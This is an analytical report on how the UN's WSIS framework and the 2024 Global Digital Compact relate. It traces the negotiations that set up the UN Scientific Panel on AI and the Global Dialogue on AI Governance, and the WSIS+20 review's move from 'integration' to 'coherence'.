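# The WSIS Process and the Global Digital Compact in UN AI Governance

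## The WSIS framework and the arrival of the Global Digital Compact, 2003–2024

The United Nations has two frameworks for digital policy. The older one grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The newer one is the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and artificial intelligence (AI) that governments adopted in New York in September 2024. Both address connectivity, skills, human rights online, Internet governance and AI. The Compact led to a scientific panel on AI and an annual intergovernmental dialogue on AI governance. Diplomats, UN agencies and civil society groups disagree about whether the Compact repeats the WSIS framework, and about which of the two should handle AI.

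### What the two summits set up

Members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, proposed the summit at a 1998 meeting in Minneapolis, and the General Assembly endorsed a two-part summit in December 2001. The ITU managed the preparations, according to *WSIS+20 Process*, a guide from the digital-policy observatory Digital Watch, and companies and civil society groups took part alongside governments.

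In Geneva, governments adopted a Declaration of Principles, which set the broad aim of an information society open to everyone, and a Plan of Action, which turned that aim into fields of work. The Tunis summit had to put the plan into motion. ITU's *WSIS Process follow-up on the Summit of the Future Outcome Documents* recounts that the summit also had to reach agreement on Internet governance, financing and follow-up. It produced the short Tunis Commitment, which reaffirmed the Geneva principles, and the much more detailed Tunis Agenda for the Information Society, which is the source of most of the later WSIS mechanisms.

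The fields of work are the eleven action lines, C1 to C11, each coordinated by one or more UN agencies. The ITU leads on infrastructure (C2) and security (C5), the UN Development Programme (UNDP) on the legal and policy environment (C6), and the UN's education and culture agency, UNESCO, on access to knowledge, media and ethics. Line C7 covers applications and has eight parts, including e-health, led by the World Health Organization, and e-agriculture, led by the Food and Agriculture Organization. The UN created the UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS) in 2006 to coordinate these agencies, and one of its stated purposes is to avoid duplication.

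Three intergovernmental bodies review progress each year. The secretariat of the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, writes an annual report on the Secretary-General's behalf. The Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) discusses the report and drafts a resolution, the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) adopts the resolution, and the General Assembly draws on both texts for its own yearly resolution on information technology. In 2024, the CSTD met in April and ECOSOC adopted the resolution in July. The Assembly also held a high-level review of the whole framework in 2015 and scheduled another for 2025.

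Internet governance was more contentious. Delegations disagreed over whether governments should have more control over domain names and Internet addresses, and the Tunis Agenda made concessions to both sides. It asked the Secretary-General to convene the Internet Governance Forum, a multi-stakeholder meeting open to companies, civil society, engineers and academics as well as governments. The Forum can discuss any Internet policy question and make recommendations "where appropriate", though participants have never settled whether or how it should do so. Its initial mandate was for five years. The General Assembly renewed it in 2010 and again in 2015, the second time for ten years.

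For governments that wanted a larger role, the Tunis Agenda promised a process of "enhanced cooperation", in which states would act on an equal footing on international Internet policy. Two CSTD working groups, in 2013–2014 and 2016–2018, tried and failed to agree on what that should mean in practice. The dispute over how much say governments should have was still unresolved when the Compact arrived, and it influenced almost everything people said about the Compact.

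### What the WSIS Forum does, and where AI came in

The WSIS Forum is separate from the Internet Governance Forum. It grew out of meetings of the agencies responsible for the action lines, which the Tunis Agenda had asked the ITU, UNESCO and UNDP to organise. In 2009 those three and UNCTAD merged these meetings into one annual event. At the Forum, agencies, governments, companies and civil society groups compare projects, review progress on the action lines and relate them to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. The ITU also keeps a database of such projects.

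In 2015 the Assembly called the WSIS Forum "a platform for discussion and sharing of best practices". Delegations do not negotiate rules or take on commitments there. The Forum can coordinate willing agencies and spread ideas, but decisions on those ideas belong to the CSTD, ECOSOC and the Assembly.

None of the eleven action lines from 2003 mentions AI, so the subject has been covered under the existing headings. When the ITU matched the Compact's commitments to the action lines, it put the one on open-source software and open AI models under infrastructure, access to knowledge, security and e-agriculture. The ITU and UNESCO, which both lead action lines, also started their own AI meetings, the AI for Good summit in 2017 and a forum on the ethics of AI in 2022. By 2024 the WSIS Forum's conclusions also covered AI. In that year's summary, the chair called for a "WSIS Plus", a stronger framework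 for "an era of fast and uncertain AI and digital developments".

The headings are broad enough for medical AI to fit under e-health without anyone renegotiating a summit text. The disadvantage of this breadth is that no agency has the lead on AI as a whole.

### The case for a new instrument

The Compact came from the Secretary-General's office rather than from the WSIS bodies. António Guterres convened a panel on digital cooperation in 2018 and issued a road map in 2020. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* records that member states pledged to improve digital cooperation that same year, on the UN's 75th anniversary. In 2021 Guterres proposed the Compact in "Our Common Agenda", a report with over 90 recommendations for strengthening the UN system, and suggested that governments agree to it at a Summit of the Future.

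Guterres made the full case in a policy brief, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023). Some 2.7 billion people were still offline, and two decades after WSIS the digital divide was "still a gulf". Guterres wrote of a "massive governance gap" and remarked that a soft toy was harder to bring to market than an AI chatbot. Stakeholders had written more than 100 sets of ethical principles for AI, but nobody was responsible for reconciling them. He also thought that digital policy discussion at the UN was fragmented and irregular, and that duplication would persist without a common framework.

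Of these arguments for a new agreement, the one about access seems the weakest, because the ITU and several action lines already exist to connect people. Slow progress there is at least as much a sign of too little funding as of missing institutions. The argument from AI is harder to answer within the WSIS framework, for the reason given above.

Support for WSIS did not always mean support for multi-stakeholder governance. In its *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact*, the Global Digital Justice Forum called for a new "democratic global digital governance framework" that would build on the WSIS outcomes. But it wanted governments to have a recognised role in policymaking, and it blamed the model in which all stakeholders sit on an "equal footing" for entrenching corporate power.

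### The dispute over the Digital Cooperation Forum

The most contested item in the brief was an annual Digital Cooperation Forum, which the Secretary-General would convene to follow up on the Compact. Governments, companies and civil society would review progress on the commitments, share evidence and lessons, and look for gaps, but would not negotiate outcomes. Guterres described a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which existing bodies would carry on in their own fields, with the Internet Governance Forum still handling the Internet, and the new forum would reduce duplication by keeping them in touch with one another.

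Global Partners Digital's *Food for thought* (2023), a digital rights group's response to the proposal, found that it largely repeated the functions of the Internet Governance Forum and risked creating a body closed to civil society. EuroDIG's *Let's promote the European vision for digital governance and cooperation* (2023) reported that participants in a European workshop that June were also worried about duplication and fragmentation. The Columbia Institute for Tele-Information's *Function Follows Form* (2023), a seminar note, added that some governments had long disliked the Internet Governance Forum's open character, and that a more intergovernmental rival could make the forum's renewal in 2025 harder.

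A comparison of the two mandates mostly supports the critics. Since 2005, the Internet Governance Forum had been responsible for linking bodies that deal with different Internet policies, spreading good practice and flagging emerging issues. Of the tasks in the brief, only the review of Compact commitments was clearly new. The WSIS Forum also overlapped, as a place for sharing practice and taking stock, but critics mentioned it much less.

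Supporters of the new forum replied that the Internet Governance Forum discusses issues but does not act on them, and that the new forum would cover AI and data as well as the Internet. Global Partners Digital, which reported the first argument, rejected it. The group pointed to the Internet Governance Forum's recently added Leadership Panel, but conceded that the extra work would need extra money.

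The leaders of the Internet Governance Forum tried to meet both points at once. In an October 2023 letter, whose signatories included the Internet pioneer Vint Cerf, they offered the Forum's annual meeting as the venue for reviewing the Compact, with a dedicated work track, progress reports from UN agencies and a yearly debate with the Secretary-General (Internet Governance Forum, 2023). On scope, they held that "digital cooperation" was essentially the same as Internet governance in the broad Tunis definition, which covers the rules and programmes that shape "the evolution and use of the Internet". That is plausible for online platforms but hard to defend for AI, because a diagnostic system in a hospital or a model inside a weapon need not use the Internet.

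There was also a dispute over who counts as a participant. The brief referred to "tripartite" engagement, which the Secretary-General's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, explained in June 2023 as governments, the private sector and civil society, with engineers included in civil society. Costerton, Wilson and Curran (2023), who led organisations that manage Internet names and addresses, objected strongly in *The Global Digital Compact*, arguing that WSIS had always treated the technical community as a separate group. Their evidence is better for 2015, when the Assembly's ten-year review listed technical and academic communities separately, than for 2005. The Tunis Agenda of that year places them "within" the other stakeholder groups, which is fairly close to Gill's description.

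In *FOC-AN Proactive Advice* (2023), outside advisers to the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of democracies, expressed concern that the UN in New York was politicised and state-centred, with delegations of generalists who had little experience of working with engineers or activists. Fiona Alexander, a former US official writing for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, went further and argued that authoritarian governments hoped to use the new forum to impose a censored Internet.

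### From proposal to final text

Sweden and Rwanda ran the consultations in the first half of 2023, and Zambia replaced Rwanda that October. The co-facilitators held a round table at the WSIS Forum (ITU, *Global Digital Compact Informal Roundtable discussions*, 2023) and later briefed UNGIS at ITU headquarters in Geneva (ITU, *Briefing by Co-Facilitators of the Global Digital Compact*). Their summary of the consultations, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Issues paper* (2023), did not mention the Digital Cooperation Forum. It reported that the Compact should not duplicate existing forums, and that participants saw gaps and a need for regular review. Alexander took the omission as proof that support for the forum was "non-existent". That is probably too strong, because the issues paper does not count who was for or against the forum, but the idea did not recover.

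When the first full draft of the Global Digital Compact came out in April 2024, Jordan Carter, a member of a mailing list on the WSIS review, noted that follow-up would use existing mechanisms and considered this a win. Jorge (2024), replying in *GDC zero draft*, was gloomier, saying that the draft seemed to treat Internet governance as a merely technical matter with no bearing on the rest. In a second letter, the leaders of the Internet Governance Forum similarly objected to separating Internet governance from the governance of technologies built on the Internet, and also to centralising review in New York.

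The wording of successive drafts moved towards the WSIS side. The April text called the UN an "indispensable platform" and referred to WSIS in general terms (reproduced in Teleanu, *Global Digital Compact*). The May revision named the Geneva and Tunis documents (Teleanu, *Global Digital Compact*, 2024). In the adopted version, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments call the UN a "critical platform" and say they will "harness existing processes". The Internet Society's *GDC Contribution June 2024* (2024) welcomed the draft's references to the WSIS Forum and the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) and asked negotiators to keep the language on the IGF.

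In the last weeks of negotiations, more than ten states broke the silence procedure, under which a draft stands unless someone objects by a deadline, and Russia proposed an amendment at the opening of the summit, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). Governments still adopted the Compact that day, 22 September 2024, as annex I to the Pact for the Future, General Assembly resolution 79/1.

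The Compact has five objectives:

1. Close digital divides and speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals.
2. Widen access to the digital economy and its benefits.
3. Foster an open, safe digital space that respects human rights.
4. Advance responsible, fair and interoperable data governance.
5. Enhance international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity.

The Global Digital Compact is a set of political commitments that states do not ratify and no body can enforce. It applies only to the "non-military domain". The Freedom Online Coalition's advisers had still expected it to carry political weight.

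The defenders of WSIS got most of what they wanted on Internet governance. In the Compact, governments reaffirmed the Geneva and Tunis provisions and recognised the Internet Governance Forum as the primary multi-stakeholder platform for Internet governance issues. The Compact does not mention the Digital Cooperation Forum. In paragraph 68, governments say they will carry out the Compact by "build[ing] on the processes and forums" that came out of WSIS, and they name the Internet Governance Forum, its national and regional offshoots and the WSIS Forum.

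Those who wanted something new did better on AI. The Compact gives AI its own objective, separate from Internet governance, and promises the new panel and dialogue. The Internet Governance Forum also did not get the reviewing role that its leaders had sought and that the Internet Society's *Contribution to the GDC Informal Consultations II March 2024* (2024) had argued for. The General Assembly kept that role and will hold a high-level review at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

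| | WSIS framework | Global Digital Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Summits in Geneva (2003) and Tunis (2005), on an ITU proposal | Secretary-General's proposal of 2021; Summit of the Future, 2024 |
| Lead bodies | ITU, UNESCO, UNDP and UNCTAD for the WSIS Forum; other agencies for particular action lines; UNGIS to coordinate | General Assembly, with support from a Secretariat office, now the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) |
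| Seat | Mainly Geneva; the Internet Governance Forum moves from country to country | New York |
| Who takes part | All stakeholders in the forums; governments in the review bodies | Governments negotiate and decide; other stakeholders contribute |
| Form of review | Yearly through the CSTD, ECOSOC and the Assembly; high-level Assembly reviews in 2015 and 2025 | High-level Assembly review at the 82nd session |

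The Assembly had thus scheduled two reviews of largely the same issues, about two years apart. Paragraph 68 invited the 2025 review of WSIS to work out how the WSIS forums would help carry out the Compact.

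## From the AI Advisory Body to the Panel and the Dialogue, 2023–August 2025

While governments were negotiating the Compact, a separate group of experts was advising Guterres only on AI. He had raised the idea in his 2020 road map, and in October 2023 he convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) for a year. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. The UN counted more than 2,000 nominations. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. Silicon Republic's *UN AI body* lists the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, among the other members.

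In December 2023, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published an interim report containing five principles for governing AI and seven functions that international institutions might perform. The members ranked the functions by how much authority each would need, from horizon-scanning and scientific consensus (the least) to compliance with agreed norms (the most). After 18 specialist consultations and more than 250 written submissions, they released their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024.

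The April draft of the Compact already included a scientific panel, an annual dialogue and a coordinating office in the Secretariat, according to CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy. Governments adopted the Compact only three days after the Advisory Body's final report came out. Given these dates, it is a little too simple to call the later scientific panel "the direct product" of an Advisory Body recommendation, as Minkara (2026) does in a piece for the UN's information centre in Washington. If the Advisory Body influenced those parts of the Compact, it probably did so through its interim report and its briefings of member states.

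### What the Advisory Body found missing

The members described a "global governance deficit" on AI and divided it into gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. To measure representation, they compared which countries were party to seven initiatives outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, ministerial statements from the Global Partnership on AI and the G7, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were party to all of them, and 118 were party to none.

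Those seven countries are the G7. Because the sample included a G7 statement, no other country could have been in every initiative. The count of 118 states in none of the initiatives is more informative. It includes 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group. The Advisory Body left out regional agreements and the UN's own texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, so the count shows only how many states had no part in the initiatives that richer countries led. Some of the 118 had taken part in AI governance elsewhere.

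The gap in coordination existed partly within the UN itself. Many UN agencies work on AI, but none has a mandate that covers the whole subject, a weakness the WSIS action lines share. On implementation, the members complained that compliance was voluntary and that people harmed by AI often had no remedy.

### The seven recommendations and the Compact

In the Compact's objective on AI, governments promised to assess where the technology is heading, make national approaches to governance more compatible, build capacity in developing countries, and promote transparency and human oversight. They adopted some of the Advisory Body's specific proposals more fully than others.

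| Recommendation | What the Advisory Body proposed | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Annual report, quarterly digests on development uses, ad hoc reports on new risks | Taken into the Compact; the 2025 resolution provides for one annual report, with thematic briefs |
| Policy dialogue | Two meetings a year, with voluntary sharing of serious AI incidents | Taken into the Compact; one meeting a year, and incidents are not a listed topic |
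| Standards exchange | A register of definitions and standards, and a place to debate them | Weakened to a call for standards bodies to cooperate |
| Capacity development network | Linked centres offering training, computing power and data | Weakened to partnerships and use of existing mechanisms |
| Global fund for AI | An independently run fund for computing, data and tools | Weakened to a request for voluntary financing options |
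| AI data framework | Common definitions and principles for AI training data | Weakened to a CSTD working group on data governance in general |
| AI office in the Secretariat | A small office reporting to the Secretary-General | Taken into the Compact with a wider remit, as ODET |

Governments accepted new bodies to study or discuss AI but hesitated over those that needed money, most clearly the proposed fund. The Compact mentions the Advisory Body's proposal for the fund only as something for the Secretary-General to consider. His later report on the subject set out options for voluntary financing, including a global fund and a platform to coordinate regional funds (Mishra and Manger, 2025, *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*). Governments gave the new work on data to the CSTD, which already reviewed WSIS.

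The Advisory Body did not recommend an international AI agency. Its members cited the practical difficulty of building larger institutions and proposed a network with light support instead. Some respondents to the interim report had also pointed out that monitoring and enforcement would require treaty obligations, and that the case for such functions "was not yet made", though some organisations had asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". The members said they did not know whether optimistic or pessimistic forecasts about AI were more likely, and that more acute risks might one day justify verification, enforcement and emergency powers. These are mostly reasons to wait and do not settle whether an agency would work.

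### Eight months of drafting

The Compact left the details of the Panel and the Dialogue to a further negotiation. Spain's Foreign Ministry, in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), dates the start of that negotiation to November 2024, when the Assembly's president, Philémon Yang, asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez Hernández and Maritza Chan Valverde, to co-facilitate it. The Assembly's president submitted the draft resolution, according to its catalogue record, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Some coverage, such as Muchai's *UN General Assembly finally adopts US-sponsored AI Modalities Resolution*, mistakenly calls the United States the sponsor, possibly through confusion with resolution 78/265 of March 2024, on safe and trustworthy AI, which the United States did propose.

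Delegations met from January 2025 and went through a first draft and four revisions, listed in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025). The drafts kept changing on who would choose the Panel's members and whether the Dialogue should lead to an agreed text.

| Draft (2025) | Who chooses the Panel | Agreed text on AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | None, only a co-chairs' summary |
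| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half elected by states and half named by the Secretary-General, appoints 40 members | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt when the Dialogue meets in New York |
| Second revision, 4 June | Secretary-General proposes a closed list of 40; Assembly appoints them | A chapter on AI in the Compact's review |
| Third revision, 24 June | As before, with at most two members per nationality | A separate Assembly resolution |
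| Fourth revision, 17 July | As before, but the limit applies to affiliation instead | A negotiated declaration, open to endorsement by other stakeholders |
| Adopted text, 26 August | As before, with both limits | "Common understandings", reached through consultations |

In their June letter, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) described the second revision as an attempt to bridge the areas of disagreement. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported on 17 June that the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, had said it could not support the draft. A week later, the third revision contained a longer clause on capacity-building, open-source AI as a topic, more frequent reporting to the Assembly and a promised resolution on AI governance. These additions were probably concessions to secure the Group's support.

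In a letter of 17 July, the co-facilitators then gave delegations less than a day, until 1 p.m. on the 18th, to object to the fourth revision (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). The adopted text differs from that draft in several places, so at least one delegation probably objected. On 26 August the Assembly adopted the final text without a vote as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025). Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution, and the United States from its references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals.

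### The terms of the Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General runs an open call with published criteria and recommends a list of 40, taking account of expertise, discipline, geography, gender and nominations by member states. The Assembly then appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country.

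The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) welcomed the zero draft's two committees and praised the 20-member expert committee as small enough to keep up with the technology. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), from civil society groups, described the division of labour between the committees as unclear. Replacing them with a single panel removed that problem.

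Global Partners Digital's criticism that the later switch to a list from the Secretary-General was a move towards a "state-centric" process is only partly right. In the first revision, as CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes it, states would have elected half of the appointment committee through a "Plenary on AI", a new subsidiary of the Assembly that would also have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work. The second revision removed both the committee and the Plenary, and had the Secretary-General choose the names on the list before states made the final decision. According to the UN's *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript of the adoption meeting, Iran complained that governments had lost their central role in nominations, while the United Kingdom wanted it on record that the nationality limit created no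 "national entitlements".

To guard against conflicts of interest, candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and must keep doing so if the Assembly appoints them. ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories had asked for disclosure to continue after appointment. The second revision of the draft only encouraged disclosure, and the third made it compulsory. The resolution has no rule on what happens after a disclosure, such as whether a member with shares in an AI company may draft a chapter on that company's products.

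The Panel's job is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one annual summary report, including thematic briefs where it sees a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula close to that of the UN's climate panel. For example, the Panel could report how well a method of testing AI models works, but it could not tell governments to require it.

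This is narrower than the role the co-facilitators first proposed. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), from February, also had the Panel assessing capabilities, scanning the horizon and giving early warning of fast-moving technologies. The International Chamber of Commerce had asked for a body that would distil existing knowledge and do no new research, and the final wording is close to that. The Panel will be slower to raise concerns as a result. It may brief the Assembly up to twice a year, but the resolution lacks the separate procedure the Advisory Body had wanted for warning governments about a new danger between annual reports.

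### The terms of the Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) brings together governments and other stakeholders for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Each meeting has a multi-stakeholder plenary with a high-level segment for governments, a presentation of the Panel's report and thematic discussions. The seven listed topics are:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
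- gaps in capacity, including access to high-performance computing
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- compatibility between different approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary that does not need anyone else's approval.

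Governments had already agreed in the Compact to hold the Dialogue in the margins of existing UN meetings. The zero draft scheduled the first Dialogue for New York in September 2025. The final text made that meeting an informal launch and placed the first full Dialogue alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2026 and the second alongside the UN's science, technology and innovation forum in New York in 2027. In the elements paper, the co-facilitators said the aim was to find synergies with other UN work on AI "with a view to combining existing meetings and fora". Saving money was surely another reason, since delegates can attend two events on one trip and the UN was cutting staff.

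The arrangement only partly addresses concerns about duplication. The civil society letter from Derechos Digitales, *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue*, warned that the Dialogue's mandate was broad enough to overlap with existing forums. The International Chamber of Commerce asked whether the Dialogue was meant to complement or replace the AI summits that governments had held since 2023. The choice of venue resolves neither concern, because a Dialogue on human rights and AI overlaps with UNESCO's forum on AI ethics wherever it meets.

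Under paragraph 8, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also hold intergovernmental consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, as an input to the Compact's review. The Group of 77 had pressed for what its statement at the adoption called "a clear outcome for the dialogue" (Group of 77, 2025), and Iran said that the Group had wanted a negotiated outcome every two years. Global Partners Digital had asked that no outcomes be negotiated by states alone. The United States joined the consensus but said that agreed understandings were unnecessary and would spoil the Dialogue as a place for frank discussion.

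The compromise dropped the words "declaration" and "negotiations" from the UN's fourth revision. It also removed the option for companies and civil society to endorse the result. They can still contribute, but only governments have to agree. The paragraph does not specify what form the understandings should take or what happens if governments reach none. The United States has put its objection on record before the work has started, so a short, general text looks more likely than a detailed one.

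### Scope, money and review

Like the Compact, the resolution is limited to non-military AI, and successive drafts extended that limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. Russia argued that other forums already dealt with military AI, chiefly the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Global Partners Digital feared that the restriction would exclude dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. The adopted wording makes that less likely, because it excludes AI "for military purposes" and so leaves room for the Panel to study a general-purpose model that armies also use, though not to assess what armies do with it.

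The Assembly gave the new bodies no budget of their own. It asked the Secretary-General in paragraph 10 to support them "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on the whole UN system. The zero draft had named ODET, the ITU and UNESCO as the core of a secretariat. The UN's second revision removed all three, and the final text mentions only a working group of UN agencies on AI. This avoided a choice between New York and Geneva but left no agency clearly responsible.

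When the resolution was adopted, a Secretariat official estimated part of the cost at $60,000 to $100,000 a year from 2026, excluding travel for members and participants, and said the rest could not be estimated until the Panel decided how it would meet. Voluntary contributions have to cover the travel. Paragraph 11 invites them from states, companies, foundations and others, and requires that they be public. Mishra and Manger, who wrote in a personal capacity (Manger works on AI governance at the German foreign ministry), noted that ODET had only a handful of secure posts and relied heavily on voluntary funds. They called for clear criteria for vetting donors, which the resolution lacks. An AI company could still pay for part of the Panel's work under the disclosure requirement, though outsiders would be able to see that it had.

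Paragraph 12 concerns the future of both bodies. Earlier drafts said that the Assembly "shall" review them during the Compact's high-level review. Since the third revision, the text has said that the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of their terms of reference. It sets no end date and does not provide for automatic renewal, so it is unclear what would happen if governments made no decision. The first Panel's term runs until February 2029, well after the review is due to begin.

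## The WSIS 20-year review and the attempt to join the two processes, 2025–2026

Governments had left the 2025 WSIS review to work out how WSIS and the Global Digital Compact should fit together. They could fold the Compact into WSIS, with the action-line agencies carrying out its commitments and the CSTD and ECOSOC reviewing the results. Or they could run the two side by side, with the General Assembly reviewing the Compact in New York and UN agencies keeping the work consistent.

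UN agencies partly joined the two processes before governments made a decision. In December 2024 UNGIS completed a matrix that matched the Compact's commitments with WSIS action lines and existing WSIS activities. According to ITU's *Global Digital Compact (GDC) Implementation Map* (2025), governments had also asked the Secretary-General, in paragraph 71 of the Compact, for a map of contributions by the UN and others. A new UN Working Group on Digital Technologies took charge of that map. The map's detailed annex, the United Nations' *GDC Implementation Map* (2025), takes its list of UN projects from the UNGIS matrix and adds the working group's milestones, so the Compact's main tracking document relies largely on work from the WSIS process.

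### The case for integration, and ODET's objection

In July 2025 ECOSOC backed integration in resolution 2025/18, *Assessment of the progress made* (2025). The resolution recommended that the action-line agencies take the Compact's commitments into their work "as appropriate" and that UNGIS write a joint road map to integrate those commitments into "the World Summit architecture". It also emphasised the CSTD's role in following up and reviewing the Compact.

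The CSTD approved the text in April by 33 votes to 1, with the United States against, and ECOSOC then adopted it by consensus, according to CADE's *ECOSOC adopts CSTD draft resolution on WSIS outcomes implementation* (2025). The Atlantic Council's *How the US retreat from the UN endangers the future of internet governance* treated the vote as a sign of declining American influence after Washington reversed its policy on the Sustainable Development Goals. The resolution has 138 paragraphs, so the vote against it is weak evidence of the US position on integration.

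The review's co-facilitators, from Kenya and Albania, carried ECOSOC's wording into their zero draft, which was open for comment until 26 September. CADE's *Zero Draft of WSIS+20 outcome document made available* (2025) noted that the draft also gave the CSTD and ECOSOC specific roles in reviewing the Compact. In its comments that autumn, the EU kept the phrase "to integrate", asked for the CSTD to review the road map as well as receive it, and wanted UNGIS recognised as the UN's "primary" coordinating mechanism on digital cooperation. Switzerland listed integration through the road map among the elements to preserve, but thought the follow-up paragraphs needed streamlining because UNGIS was to prepare one road map and the action-line agencies others.

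Civil society groups took a similar position. The digital rights coalition GDRC (2025) applauded the steps towards integration, and the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) said it "unequivocally" endorsed the paragraphs that aligned the two processes. GDRC also pointed out that civil society groups were finding it harder to travel to the United States. It made this point about the review itself, but the difficulty is also a practical reason to prefer follow-up in Geneva.

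The Group of 77 and China put more weight on financing. Their July submission, *The WSIS+20 Submission, G-77 & China Inputs* (2025), credited WSIS with significant contributions to bridging the digital divide. CADE's *G77 and China outline priorities for WSIS+20 review* lists their main demands as stronger financing, a renewed commitment to the original WSIS mandate and fairer governance for developing countries. Commitment to the original mandate is compatible with integrating the two processes, but the Group did not press hardest on the structure of follow-up.

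The main argument for integration was that two sets of meetings and reports would waste money. Digital Watch's *Bridging Visions* reports that several speakers at a July 2025 session on the two processes warned against parallel mechanisms when the UN was short of resources. Duplicate meetings and reports would have burdened small delegations most.

UN ODET objected, telling the co-facilitators that the request for a road map to integrate the Compact was "redundant" and could be "counterproductive" to avoiding duplication. The objection was reasonable, because the matrix and the implementation map already matched the two sets of commitments, and a third document would repeat much of their content. But neither document established which body should hold agencies to account for the Compact. Integration would have given that role to the CSTD and ECOSOC.

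The agencies also had institutional interests at stake. ODET supports the Compact's follow-up and would probably have lost influence if that work had moved to the WSIS bodies. The ITU, which provides the UNGIS secretariat, asked governments in its *Input to the WSIS+20 Zero Draft* (2025) to recognise the UNGIS matrix as the basis of the Compact's implementation map.

### From "integrate" to "coherence"

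Governments changed the purpose of the road map during the autumn. The first revision, which the United Nations (2025) issued on 7 November, dropped "integrate" from the request to UNGIS. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), weakened the link further. It appeared as resolution 80/173 on 17 December.

| | ECOSOC, July 2025 | Zero draft | First revision, 7 November | Resolution 80/173, 17 December |
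|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of the joint road map | "Integrate" the Compact's commitments into the WSIS architecture | The same | "Strengthen coherence" between the two processes | "Strengthen coherence" between the two |
| CSTD's role on the Compact | Part of its follow-up and review | Review progress on its commitments | Review progress in aligning the two sets of commitments | One of several contributors to the Assembly's review |
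| Secretary-General's report to the CSTD | Yearly, on WSIS | Yearly, on WSIS and the Compact | Yearly, on WSIS with updates on the Compact | Every two years, on WSIS |

A mandate to integrate would have made the Compact's commitments part of the WSIS work programme. Under a mandate for coherence, the two frameworks keep their own commitments and reviews, and agencies try to prevent overlap or conflict between them. The change therefore partly met ODET's objection, since UNGIS still had to write a road map but no longer had to incorporate the Compact into the WSIS work programme.

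Supporters of integration can still find some encouragement in paragraph 122. In it, governments called for a "unified" approach and asked for a road map "consistent with the recommendations of the Economic and Social Council" (ECOSOC), which had recommended integration. In paragraph 113, they also asked the action-line agencies to write road maps linking their work to Compact commitments, which preserves part of what ECOSOC wanted.

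The Assembly's decision is still better read as seeking coherence between the two processes than as integrating them. ECOSOC had only recommended what the review should decide, and the Assembly had that recommendation in front of it when it chose a different verb. The Assembly also removed the CSTD's separate task of reviewing progress on the Compact, and this removal would make little sense if it had meant to integrate the two.

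The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus. The United States explained its position, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, and Saudi Arabia expressed reservations on various paragraphs.

### What resolution 80/173 assigns, and to whom

The WSIS side did well on Internet governance. Paragraph 99 makes the Internet Governance Forum permanent, ending its fixed-term renewals, and gives it a secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. Governments called for "appropriate staffing and resources" but asked the Secretary-General to propose how to pay for them. Paragraph 110 provides for the WSIS Forum to continue annually.

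Paragraph 121 names UNGIS as the UN's inter-agency mechanism for "policy coherence and programme coordination on digital matters". It omits the word "primary", which the EU had wanted, but states that the ITU provides the secretariat. ODET had suggested asking the Secretary-General to arrange a permanent secretariat, without naming the ITU. In paragraph 109, governments "note" the establishment of ODET, which they had welcomed in the November draft.

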